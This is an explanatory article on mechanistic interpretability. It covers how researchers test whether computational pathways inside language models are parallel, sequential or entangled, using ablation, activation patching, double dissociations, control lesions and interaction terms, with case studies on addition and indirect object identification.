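# Testing whether pathways inside a language model are independent: causal evidence and its pitfalls

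## What parallel, sequential and entangled computation mean inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, cut into tokens (words, parts of words, or numbers), and computes a score for every token that could come next. Training sets the network's weights, so nobody writes down the procedure that turns the text into scores. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures by finding out which parts of the network do what.

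Researchers sometimes report that a model reaches an answer along more than one route. For the sum 36+59, one route may produce the last digit, 5, while another produces a rough estimate of 92. Each route is a pathway, meaning a set of linked components or features that carries information from the input towards the output. Knowing whether two pathways are independent helps people predict what a model will do when one of them fails, or remove one behaviour without damaging another. But "independent" can refer to several different claims, and an experiment can support one of them without settling the others.

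### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding, which represents the token and its position. Each layer in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers usually say that layers "read from" the stream and "write to" it.

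Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, write to the stream. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Some of its weights determine how strongly it attends to each earlier position, and a separate set determines what it copies from there and in which directions it writes the copy. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a non-linear function and writes the result back. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

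The built-in parts of a model, such as heads, MLP layers and neurons, match human concepts poorly. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses features instead. A feature is a learned direction or unit of activity that tends to correspond to one concept, such as "ends in 6". The study's features come from training a more readable substitute for the MLP layers.

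### A channel that every component shares

Components of a transformer cannot be shown to be independent by pointing to a missing connection, as two modules in an electrical device can. All their outputs go into one sum, so any component can influence any later one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) accordingly treats the whole model as a graph with links even between distant layers. Elhage and colleagues quantify these links by multiplying the matrix with which one layer writes to the sum by the matrix with which a later layer reads from it. The product is a set of "virtual weights" between the two layers, however many layers lie in between. These weights are all zero only if the later layer reads none of the directions that the earlier one writes.

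Two heads can easily write to separate subspaces of the stream and never interact, because the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a head typically works with 64 or 128. But a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons that can already have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, so some overlap is almost unavoidable. Ameisen and colleagues saw the effect in their own features, where pairs that are never active on the same text can still have large virtual weights between them. A connection in the weights is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it, and researchers have to check what passes through it on actual prompts.

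The architecture rules out only a few links. During a single pass, heads in the same layer cannot feed each other and later layers cannot feed earlier ones. Later tokens also cannot influence earlier ones. These limits do little to keep pathways that span many layers from affecting each other. The shared stream also makes pathways hard to cut. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that every component has a bypass, so blocking one head does not stop the information it was reading from reaching all the later layers.

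### A sum and a sentence

Addition is one of two cases that recur in the debate over independent pathways. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced which features contributed to the answer, 95. On their account, early features separately represent each number's last digit and rough size. The proposed last-digit pathway runs through a feature that responds to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", then through a feature for sums ending in 5. The proposed magnitude pathway, which they divide into a low-precision and a moderate-precision path, combines the rough sizes into a sum near 92. Both pathways feed into features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit of the right answer.

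The middle step is necessary because the model cannot get from the two numbers to their sum in one step. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If f(a, b) is that weighted sum for the numbers a and b, then f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) must equal f(1, 3) + f(2, 4), because each number contributes separately. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both f(1, 4) and f(2, 3) to be above the threshold. At least one of f(1, 3) and f(2, 4) would then be above it too, so the feature would wrongly activate on 1+3 or 2+4. Each pathway therefore has to be a short sequence of steps.

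The other case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right token is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The paper scored the model by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of them.

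Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Another route provides the same information in two steps. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it, and induction heads, active at the second "John", attend to that word. Either way, the signal includes the position of the first "John". At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this signal to three name movers, making them attend less to "John". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, normally "Mary", into the output.

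Of the remaining two groups, one is a pair of negative name movers, which attend to a name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes. The other group is eight backup name movers, which do little of the copying in the intact model but do more of it once a researcher removes the regular name movers, a form of self-repair.

### Parallel, sequential, entangled

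Two pathways are parallel if neither feeds the other, sequential if one feeds the other, and entangled if they share parts or influence each other on the way. All pathways to the same answer meet by the logits at the latest, so the terms apply to the part before they join. In the IOI circuit, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads detect the repeated name in parallel, and the S-inhibition heads and the name movers work in sequence.

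Statisticians drew the same distinction for causes that act through intermediate variables, or mediators. *A classical regression framework for mediation analysis* distinguishes a "parallel multiple mediator model" from a "serial" one and warns that the serial model relies on assumptions about direction that the data may be unable to check. In a transformer, the order of the layers fixes the direction, but it doesn't settle whether an earlier pathway affects a later one. With two mediators, an effect can pass through either one alone, through both in turn or through neither. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* shows that there is no natural way to assign the part passing through both, which analysts can count towards either mediator. The same ambiguity arises when someone asks how much of an answer is "due to" a pathway that feeds a second one.

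Showing that A affects B and that B affects the output does not show that A affects the output through B. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, yet the hiker would also have survived had there been no boulder. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks because so many routes run between any two points.

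Whether two pathways count as entangled depends heavily on the unit of description. Li and Subramani extracted circuits (sets of components responsible for a task) for six tasks, including addition and IOI, in five models. When the units were whole heads and MLP layers, one of their two extraction methods produced circuits for different tasks that shared an average of 56 per cent of their combined components. Removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When the units were single neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's. So two pathways may use the same MLP layer but different neurons within it.

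A language model can keep units of information separate without using separate components to process them. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes small transformers trained on data that require several independent updates, each with its own subspace of the residual stream. Some attention heads served one update, some jointly carried out a single update, and some contributed to several at once.

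### Four claims behind one word

Someone who calls pathways A and B independent may be making any of these claims:

- No feeding: nothing that A computes enters B, and nothing that B computes enters A.
- Separate disabling: a researcher can switch off A and leave B's activity unchanged, and the reverse.
- Additive effects: switching off both lowers the score by the sum of what each costs alone.
- Separate inputs: A and B draw on different tokens or different early features.

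The requirement that each pathway can be disabled separately draws on the oldest idea. It goes back to the psychologist Saul Sternberg, who defined the modules of a mental process as parts that one can modify without affecting the others, according to Kersten (2016) in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*.

If neither of two pathways feeds the other, disabling one will leave the other intact, provided that the researcher disables nothing else. This is easy to get wrong when the pathways share an input. Suppose an early feature records that the first number is 36. Pathway A uses it to extract the 6, and pathway B uses it to extract "in the thirties". Neither uses the other's output. But if the early feature wrongly records 47, both pathways go wrong, and across many prompts their activity will rise and fall together as though one drove the other. A researcher who tries to disable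 A by removing the shared feature will disable B as well, and may conclude that A feeds B. Disabling A downstream of the shared feature would have left B intact.

Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B seems to contain computations that share inputs but don't feed into one another. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a module in layer 18 that adds two numbers by computing several remainders in parallel. For 6+8, it computes 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10, which together help to determine the answer, 14. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, the heads draw mainly on different words, but one group feeds into the other. The S-inhibition heads, which attend mainly to the second "John", steer the name movers, which attend mainly to "Mary".

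Two pathways can also be disabled separately even when one feeds the other. If B receives the same fact from A and from a third source, switching off A may change nothing in B, even though A was feeding B.

The effects of ablating two circuits can add even when one circuit feeds the other, and they can fail to add when neither does. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits that run side by side, neither feeding the other, and join in an OR. If the score is 4 with either or both circuits and 0 with neither, ablating one circuit has no effect, but ablating both lowers the score by 4, which is more than the sum of the separate effects.

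The effects of removing A and B can add even when A feeds B. Suppose A contributes 1 unit to the output, and B contributes 1 unit of its own plus 1 derived from A, for a total of 3. The first unit is worth 2 points of score and each further unit is worth 1, so the intact model scores 4. Without A, only B's own unit is left and the score is 2. Without B, only A's unit is left and the score is also 2. Without either, the score is 0. The separate losses of 2 and 2 add up to the joint loss of 4 because the diminishing returns at the output happen to cancel the effect of the link. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that effects always add when everything downstream is a linear function of the stream, but the later layers of a transformer are not linear. The interaction, meaning the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses, is therefore informative but does not by itself show how two pathways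 are connected.

### Ablation and patching

We need interventions to tell these claims apart. Ablation removes the contribution of a component or feature and puts another value in its place. Zero ablation uses zeros, so a name mover writes nothing. Mean ablation uses the average over many prompts, so the name mover writes "some name" without favouring "Mary". Resampled ablation uses the value from one other prompt, so the name mover writes a different name, such as "Alice".

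Zero is an arbitrary choice because later components may rely on the usual level of activity, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that averages and resampled values delete the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep what is constant. The result therefore depends on which prompts are chosen. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice. Similarly, if a researcher studying addition averaged only over problems whose answers end in 5, the average would preserve that last digit, and the last-digit pathway would look dispensable.

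Papers disagree about replacing a component's activity with its mean. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* counts this among the methods that keep a model near its normal range of activity. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) relays the argument that means, like zeros, push the model too far from any state that a real input could produce. The choice of replacement can greatly affect the result. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the three methods agreed to within seven percentage points when researchers removed the components that mattered for a prediction. When they kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros and in 3 per cent with resampled values. Zeros inflated the result because they also removed the components that counteracted the prediction.

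Activation patching replaces an activation inside the model with the value it takes on a different, carefully matched prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves, for example, the output of one MLP layer. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of the original, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". This tests only the difference between the prompts, because what they share, such as being in English and about a landmark, stays fixed.

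What a swap tests depends on its direction. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether a part is necessary. For example, a researcher inserts a head's output from "The managers" into a run on "The manager" and checks whether the prediction changes from "is" to "are". Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether a part is sufficient. In this case, the researcher inserts the head's output from "The manager" into a run on "The managers" and checks whether "is" comes back. If the answer depends on two pathways both working, noising either one breaks it, and denoising only one restores nothing. If either pathway is enough, noising one has no effect, and denoising one restores the answer. A researcher who only noises single parts can therefore miss redundant pathways, which are the ones a claim of parallel computation is about.

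Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by importance under each of the two directions and compared the rankings. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in a single word, the rankings in GPT-2 small were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996). For IOI with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

Denoising can also mislead a test of independence, because a value saved late in the clean run already reflects the earlier components that fed into it. If patching in the clean value of a feature at the end of the magnitude pathway restores the right answer, the pathway may still depend on the last-digit features, since they may have influenced that value in the clean run.

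Finally, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure success by logit difference rather than probability, because components add to logits more or less directly. The same 2-point rise in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so effects that add on one scale generally don't add on the other. The logit difference also cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that only predicts that some name comes next. But general damage to the model can lower the wrong answer's logit. This can look like an improvement, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

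In addition problems, the choice of wrong token also determines which pathway the measure can detect. If the correct answer is 95, the logit of 95 minus the logit of 94 mostly tests the last digit, because both numbers are about the right size. The logit of 95 minus the logit of 85 tests the magnitude, because both numbers end in 5.

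## Ablating one pathway while the other survives

If two pathways run in parallel, a researcher should be able to break either one and find the other still working. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Their evidence for one usually comes from two patients, one who has lost ability X but kept Y and another who has lost Y but kept X. If only half of the pattern appears, they call it a single dissociation. In a language model, a researcher can ablate each pathway in turn in the same network, and can examine the network's internal activity as well as its answers.

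### The logic in both directions

Suppose that pathways A and B each consist of several stages. The researcher disables an early stage of A and then checks A's later stages, B's later stages and the output. A's later stages should become inactive, since otherwise the ablation has failed to disable the pathway. B's later stages should stay as active as before, and the output should change as expected from the loss of A. The researcher then restores A, disables an early stage of B and repeats the checks.

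The lesion must be at the earliest stage that belongs to A alone. It has to come after any input that the pathways share, but a late lesion would leave most of A running, and A's early stages could still be feeding B.

After ablating one pathway, researchers need to measure the other directly, because the model's output doesn't show whether it still works. If a model gets 36+59 wrong after losing its last-digit pathway, the magnitude pathway may have failed too, or it may be intact but unable to identify 95 by itself. If the answer stays right, other components may have compensated for the loss.

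Testing in only one direction is not enough to distinguish parallel pathways from a chain. If A feeds B, disabling B leaves A intact because A comes first. In the IOI circuit, removing the name movers does not affect the S-inhibition heads, which are in earlier layers. A researcher who ran only this test could mistake the two groups for separate pathways. Removing the S-inhibition heads would show that they are not, because the name movers then attend more to "John".

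If every link carries something that the receiving pathway needs, the possible results are these:

| Arrangement | After disabling A early | After disabling B early |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | A fails, B survives | A survives, B fails |
| A feeds B | Both fail | A survives, B fails |
| B feeds A | A fails, B survives | Both fail |
| Each feeds the other | Both fail | Both fail |

A double dissociation shows directly that a researcher can disable each pathway without disabling the other. Concluding that neither pathway feeds the other also requires that neither has a backup source for the input the other would supply.

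### Suppressing one digit of 36+59

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported a test in both directions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They grouped features with similar roles into what they call supernodes. They reversed the sign of one supernode's activity at a time and measured the later supernodes and the output.

Suppressing the features for a final 6 or a final 9 on the input numbers shut down the whole last-digit pathway. Activity fell in the features for the combination 6+9 and for sums ending in 5 and in 95. The magnitude pathway, including the features for sums near 92, stayed "mostly intact". Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number shut down the features that combine the rough sizes and the feature for the approximate sum, but did not affect the last-digit pathway.

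With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently gave the wrong answer 98. The 9 in the tens place fits a magnitude pathway that still works, and the 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as though the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such interpretations of the digits "with a grain of salt".

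Both wrong answers are in the nineties, so the odd 91 doesn't count against the survival of the magnitude pathway. It does suggest that nobody fully understands what the damaged last-digit pathway was doing. If that pathway had stopped contributing, the model should have been left with a rough estimate and spread its probability over several answers, as it did when the researchers suppressed the features for 6+9 and the output spread over about five numbers. The model's confidence in 98 suggests that the damage substituted a different last digit rather than removing the last-digit information.

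### Michael Jordan and "sport"

The same study includes a similar experiment on a small research model with 18 layers. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model answers "basketball" with 65 per cent confidence. One proposed pathway starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and runs through features for basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

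Suppressing either starting group had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" and a comparatively smaller one on the other group. Ameisen and colleagues took this as confirming that the paths are parallel. It is weaker evidence than the addition result, because a comparatively smaller effect could still be a real influence. One direction of the test is also uninformative insofar as the Michael Jordan features are active on the name itself, because suppressing features on the later word "sport" cannot change features on earlier tokens. Measurements at the end of the prompt, which both pathways reach, would be more informative. They would show whether the basketball features stay active when the "sport" features are suppressed, and whether the features for naming any sport stay active when the Michael Jordan features are suppressed.

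### How the procedure can favour independence

Both experiments use constrained patching. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, the trained substitute for the MLP layers, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of many. The experimenter therefore has to choose a range of layers in which to suppress a feature. Adding the change separately at each layer could count it twice, because the MLP output at layer 3 may already reflect the change at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs for the whole range in advance and fixing the outputs at those values.

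This blocks knock-on effects within the patched range. Suppose the feature is in layer 1 and the patch covers layers 1 to 5. A feature of pathway B in layer 3 may change in response, but the patch overwrites any effect that change would have had through the MLPs of layers 4 and 5. If pathway A affects B through such a step, B will appear to survive because the experimenter has held part of it fixed. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range, which lets these effects through. But it relies on the substitute model at each step, and errors can cascade.

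Measuring direct effects barely tests the claim. The researchers also keep the attention patterns fixed, so A cannot influence where B's heads attend. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a fixed linear quantity, and the researchers derived their diagram of the pathways from these same quantities. They point out that the experiment is therefore "nearly forced" to confirm direct links. Likewise, if the diagram has no direct link from A to B, the experiment is unlikely to find a direct effect. Only indirect effects can give a surprising result, and constrained patching removes some of them.

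Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers, typically by trying several and using the one with the largest effect. This choice can matter, as they show with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes as "DAG". The features for "Analytics" work mostly through intermediate features in layer 13 and beyond. The effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extends further, because the patch then covers the intermediate features too. The range that most damages the answer may not be the one that most damages pathway B. Measuring B's activity at every range, or at the range where B is most damaged, would better support independence.

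Reversing the sign of a feature is a stronger intervention than ablation. It changes an activity of 3 to −3, a value the feature never has in normal operation, and so subtracts twice the feature's usual contribution. Setting features to zero often failed to change the prediction, probably because the features capture the mechanism incompletely, so the researchers used negative values. In the "DAG" example, setting one group of features to −1 times their original activity had only a minor effect, and a clear effect required −5 times.

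On balance, negative steering probably makes a finding of independence less likely. A double dose is more likely to disturb B, so B's survival is stronger evidence of independence. But negative steering can also hide a link between the pathways. A negative push along one direction is a positive push along the opposite one, and if features of B respond to that push, it could make up for input that B has lost.

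Two reporting choices can also hide damage. Ameisen and colleagues plot the total activity of each group as a fraction of its original value, so a rise in one feature can offset a fall in another. They also set no threshold for "mostly intact", so losses of 5 per cent and 30 per cent could both qualify, although a 30 per cent loss would suggest that the pathways are entangled.

None of this shows that the addition result is wrong. The contrast between the two directions is hard to explain if one pathway depends heavily on the other. But the experiment could have missed weak links, as well as links through attention or blocked steps.

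### Other evidence on addition

Earlier evidence that models add along several routes comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). The researchers studied four open models and concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour certain answers. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others respond to an even first number or to results that leave a given remainder when divided by a particular number. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough to account for most of the arithmetic, and the researchers could assign 91 per cent of these to at least one type of rule.

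They then set all neurons of one type to zero and compared 100 problems to which that type's rule applied with 100 to which it did not. On average, accuracy fell more where the rule applied, by 29 points from 95 per cent. The loss was partial, partly because each problem draws on several rules and the remaining ones still support the right answer. This result fits parallel routes, but the comparison is between problems and does not establish that the neurons for other rules kept their normal activity. Many neurons also belong to more than one type, so setting two different types to zero can disable some of the same neurons.

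In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers. They found that each number corresponds to a position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call the combined shape a generalized helix. The circle of period 10 encodes the number's last digit, while the line and the circle of period 100 carry more information about its size.

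In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark took problems with one number altered and patched in the representation of the original number. At the best layer, the full representation raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34, and the nine-parameter helix alone raised it by 7.21. Removing the helix did about as much harm as removing the entire representation. These results show that the model uses the helix, but the experiments patched or removed the helix as a whole. A double dissociation would require removing the circle of period 10, checking that the computation with period 100 survives, and then doing the reverse. The circles are mostly at right angles to each other, which should make it feasible to remove one without the other. It is less clear whether separate neurons process them, because their formula for a neuron's input includes terms for all four periods.

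*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) describes interventions on single digits. The main models in the study treat a three-digit number as one token, so they must produce all three digits of a sum at once. For each digit position, the researchers selected the MLP neurons whose activity best distinguished the additions in that position, such as 7+1 and 4+3. They then swapped these neurons' activity between problems. If the neurons for the units digit receive their values from 261+512=773 during a run on 347+231=578, the answer should become 573. This is a stricter test than ablation, because general damage would be very unlikely to produce exactly 573.

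In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units neurons changed the answer to the intended one in 51 per cent of additions, compared with 33 per cent for the tens neurons and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. The units swap in the 8B model lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 points on average. Of these, 31 points went to the intended answer and 18 to other mixtures of digits from the two sums, mostly because the tens digit had changed along with the units. The remaining 30 went to answers that were not a mixture of the two sums. In OLMo 2 7B, the units swap added 28 points to the probability of the intended answer, but it also added 11 points to an answer in which only the hundreds digit had changed.

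These results are evidence that the digits are controlled largely separately, with some leakage. But the intervention is heavy, because the neuron groups are large. In Llama 3 8B, an average of about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the digit groups.

Most of these experiments also left out sums with a carry, which is where the digits depend on each other. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues ran the model on 347+231 but gave the units neurons their values from 347+415, where 7+5 produces a carry. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582, so the units neurons seem to set the units digit without passing the carry to the tens. They infer that a separate mechanism handles carries. That mechanism would have to link the units to the tens, so the digit groups could be separate even though the digits are not computed independently.

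Even when an intervention produces the predicted answer, the model may not normally compute its answer that way. *Parasite Features* (2026) looked for a "carry-one" feature in two-digit addition. Switching off such a feature should lower the tens digit by one. The study found what it calls parasite features, which let an intervention produce the expected effect through a spurious pathway. It also found them in a deliberately nonsensical task that combined unrelated grammatical features.

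*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a split in this literature between accounts based on heuristics and those based on more structured pathways. The two may be compatible, because Baeumel and colleagues found many of the same simple rules when they inspected the most selective neurons in their digit groups. For example, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. The findings agree on the broad division between last digits and size, although the models and methods differ. The test on Haiku is still the most direct, because it measured the later stages of each pathway after disabling the other.

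### The debate in neuropsychology

Long before language models existed, psychologists argued over what dissociations prove. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice made the classic case for requiring double dissociations. If a patient fails at one task and succeeds at another, the failed task may be harder, so any damage to a system both tasks share would affect it first. A second patient with the opposite pattern rules out this explanation, at least in its simple form.

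The same point applies to addition. Suppose a lesion makes the model's representation of numbers less precise, so that its answers are off by two or three. The model will then often get the last digit of 95 wrong but keep the rough size, even if a single mechanism produces both. In the Haiku experiment, suppressing the last-digit features left the magnitude intact, which is therefore less informative than the reverse result. A loss of precision is much less able to explain why the last-digit pathway survived when the magnitude information was gone.

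But even a double dissociation doesn't prove that there are separate modules. Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage to a neural network without separate modules could produce one, as Roll, Kries and colleagues recount in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026). In their networks, which learned to read words, damage to one set of connections harmed abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set harmed concrete words more. Both sets helped to read all words but did different jobs, and abstract and concrete words depended on those jobs to different degrees.

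The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner objected to inferring separate modules from a double dissociation, because other arrangements could produce one too. A double dissociation also depends on finding no effect, and a small effect may have escaped notice.

Language model researchers can measure the stages of pathway B directly, whereas neuropsychologists have to infer a pathway's condition from performance on a task. Direct measurement helps with Plaut and Shallice's problem, because researchers can see from the network's internal activity that both kinds of input use the same connections. It helps less with Dunn and Kirsner's problem, because "mostly intact" is still a claim that an effect is absent.

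### Controls

Any lesion disturbs a network to some degree, so researchers need to compare a targeted lesion with a random one of the same size. Two studies that imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, got opposite results from this comparison. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), damaging a random 2 per cent of the units hardly affected a model's reply to "How are you today?", while targeted damage to the same share produced replies like those of patients. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), random sets of units matched the patients' overall pattern of errors as well as the targeted sets did, so the choice of units made no difference to that result.

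A random control lesion that matches only the number of units may not be enough. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared targeted lesions with intact models and with randomly damaged ones. Removing the top 1 per cent of a set of parameters that mattered across languages raised one model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The model kept its general function when they applied the same cut-off to parameters specific to one language. A small lesion can therefore destroy a model's general function or leave it intact, depending on which parameters it removes. A good random control should match the layers and the size of the disturbance to the residual stream as well as the number of units. Nikankin and colleagues used a fairly strict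 control, comparing neurons whose rules applied to a problem with equally many neurons whose rules did not, all drawn from those already known to matter for arithmetic. Ablating the neurons whose rules applied still did much more harm.

When testing a claim of independence, the random control can also supply the missing threshold for "mostly intact". Suppose suppressing pathway A lowers the activity of pathway B by 12 per cent. If random lesions of the same strength lower it by 10 to 14 per cent, there is no sign of a specific link between A and B. If they lower it by only 2 per cent, A probably feeds B or shares parts with it.

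Researchers should also check whether their two lesions overlap. In a model with N heads, two random lesions of m and n heads will share about m × n / N heads. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used this formula to compare lesions that imitated different kinds of aphasia. The lesions for aphasia in general and for one of its subtypes, Broca's aphasia, shared 236 heads over 15 pairs, against 98 expected by chance. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic in five models, but they warn that even a few shared links may account for much of the effect.

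Kisako and colleagues also show how to match tasks. Arithmetic and grammar differ in vocabulary, structure and difficulty, and any of these could make their circuits differ, so the researchers included calculations written in words, expressions that the model only had to spell out, and a pair of parsing tasks, one on sentences and one on arithmetic expressions. The circuits for calculation in digits and in words were similar. The circuit for parsing sentences did poorly at parsing expressions, and vice versa, although both tasks require finding the structure of the input. Llama 3.1 8B scored 95 per cent on parsing sentences and nearly 100 per cent on parsing expressions, so a large gap in difficulty is unlikely to explain this result. For two pathways within one task, researchers can similarly choose measures of A and B that random damage impairs about equally.

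The lesion must be strong enough to disrupt pathway A. If A still works, B's survival doesn't show whether B depends on A. Roll and colleagues compared lesions to attention and MLP layers only when the model, layer and severity were the same. In models with about a billion parameters, the two kinds of lesion led to different mixtures of symptoms. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms.

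Finally, the test needs many prompts. The units swap can turn 578 into 573, but in Llama 3 8B it gave the intended answer only about half the time. The Haiku interventions concern a single sum, 36+59, which may be a favourable one. Its answer, 95, is in the middle of the nineties, so an estimate that is off by three or four still has the right tens digit. For 34+55=89 or 36+55=91, the same error could change the tens digit, so ablating the last-digit pathway could seem to damage the magnitude pathway too. A fair test would include both kinds of sum and measure the features for approximate size directly, as well as reading the tens digit off the answer.

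## Ablating both pathways and testing whether the effects add up

A double dissociation requires ablating each pathway separately. Ablating both in the same run shows whether losing one pathway changes how much the other matters. Researchers only need to measure the model's output score, so they can run this experiment without knowing which later features belong to which pathway.

### Four runs and one number

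The researcher runs the same prompts under four conditions: both pathways intact, A ablated, B ablated, and both ablated. The drop for an ablation is the intact score minus the score after the ablation. Then:

interaction = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

The interaction is how much more removing B lowers the model's score when A is already gone. If removing B lowers the score by 1 point in the intact model and by 3 points in a model without A, the interaction is 2 points. The formula is symmetric, so removing A also lowers the score by 2 points more when B is already gone.

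Four simple arrangements give these results:

| Arrangement | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: each pathway adds 1 point | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Chain: A feeds B, and only B reaches the output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AND: parallel pathways, and the answer needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR: parallel pathways, and either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

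In the chain, ablating A removes B's input, so ablating B as well causes no further loss. In the AND, ablating either pathway already loses the point. Both cases give identical numbers, so output measurements alone cannot distinguish a chain from a parallel AND. Heimersheim and Nanda give serial dependence, such as a later head relying on an earlier one, as an example of an AND structure in real transformers. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to check B's activity while A is ablated, or patch the link from A to B.

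Ablations that share components can also produce a negative interaction. Suppose three heads each add 1 point to the model's score, and a researcher assigns heads 1 and 2 to pathway A and heads 2 and 3 to pathway B. Ablating either pathway alone lowers the score by 2 points, but ablating both lowers it by only 3, because both pathways include head 2.

The interaction is also harder to measure than a single drop, because it combines four scores. If the four averages had equal, independent errors, the interaction's error would be twice that of each average. Using the same prompts in all four conditions cancels much of this noise, but the interaction can still differ between prompts. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, looked for an IOI circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found a measurable interaction between components in different layers in three of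 the five task instances tested.

### Effects that add on one scale and interact on another

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model, ablating either pathway lowers it by 2, and ablating both lowers it by 4. The interaction is then zero. If only two names compete, the probability of the right name is 0.982 in the intact model, 0.881 after one ablation and 0.5 after both. Either ablation alone lowers this probability by 0.101, and ablating both lowers it by 0.482, which gives an interaction of about 0.28. Measuring probability instead of logit difference therefore makes two additive pathways look partly redundant.

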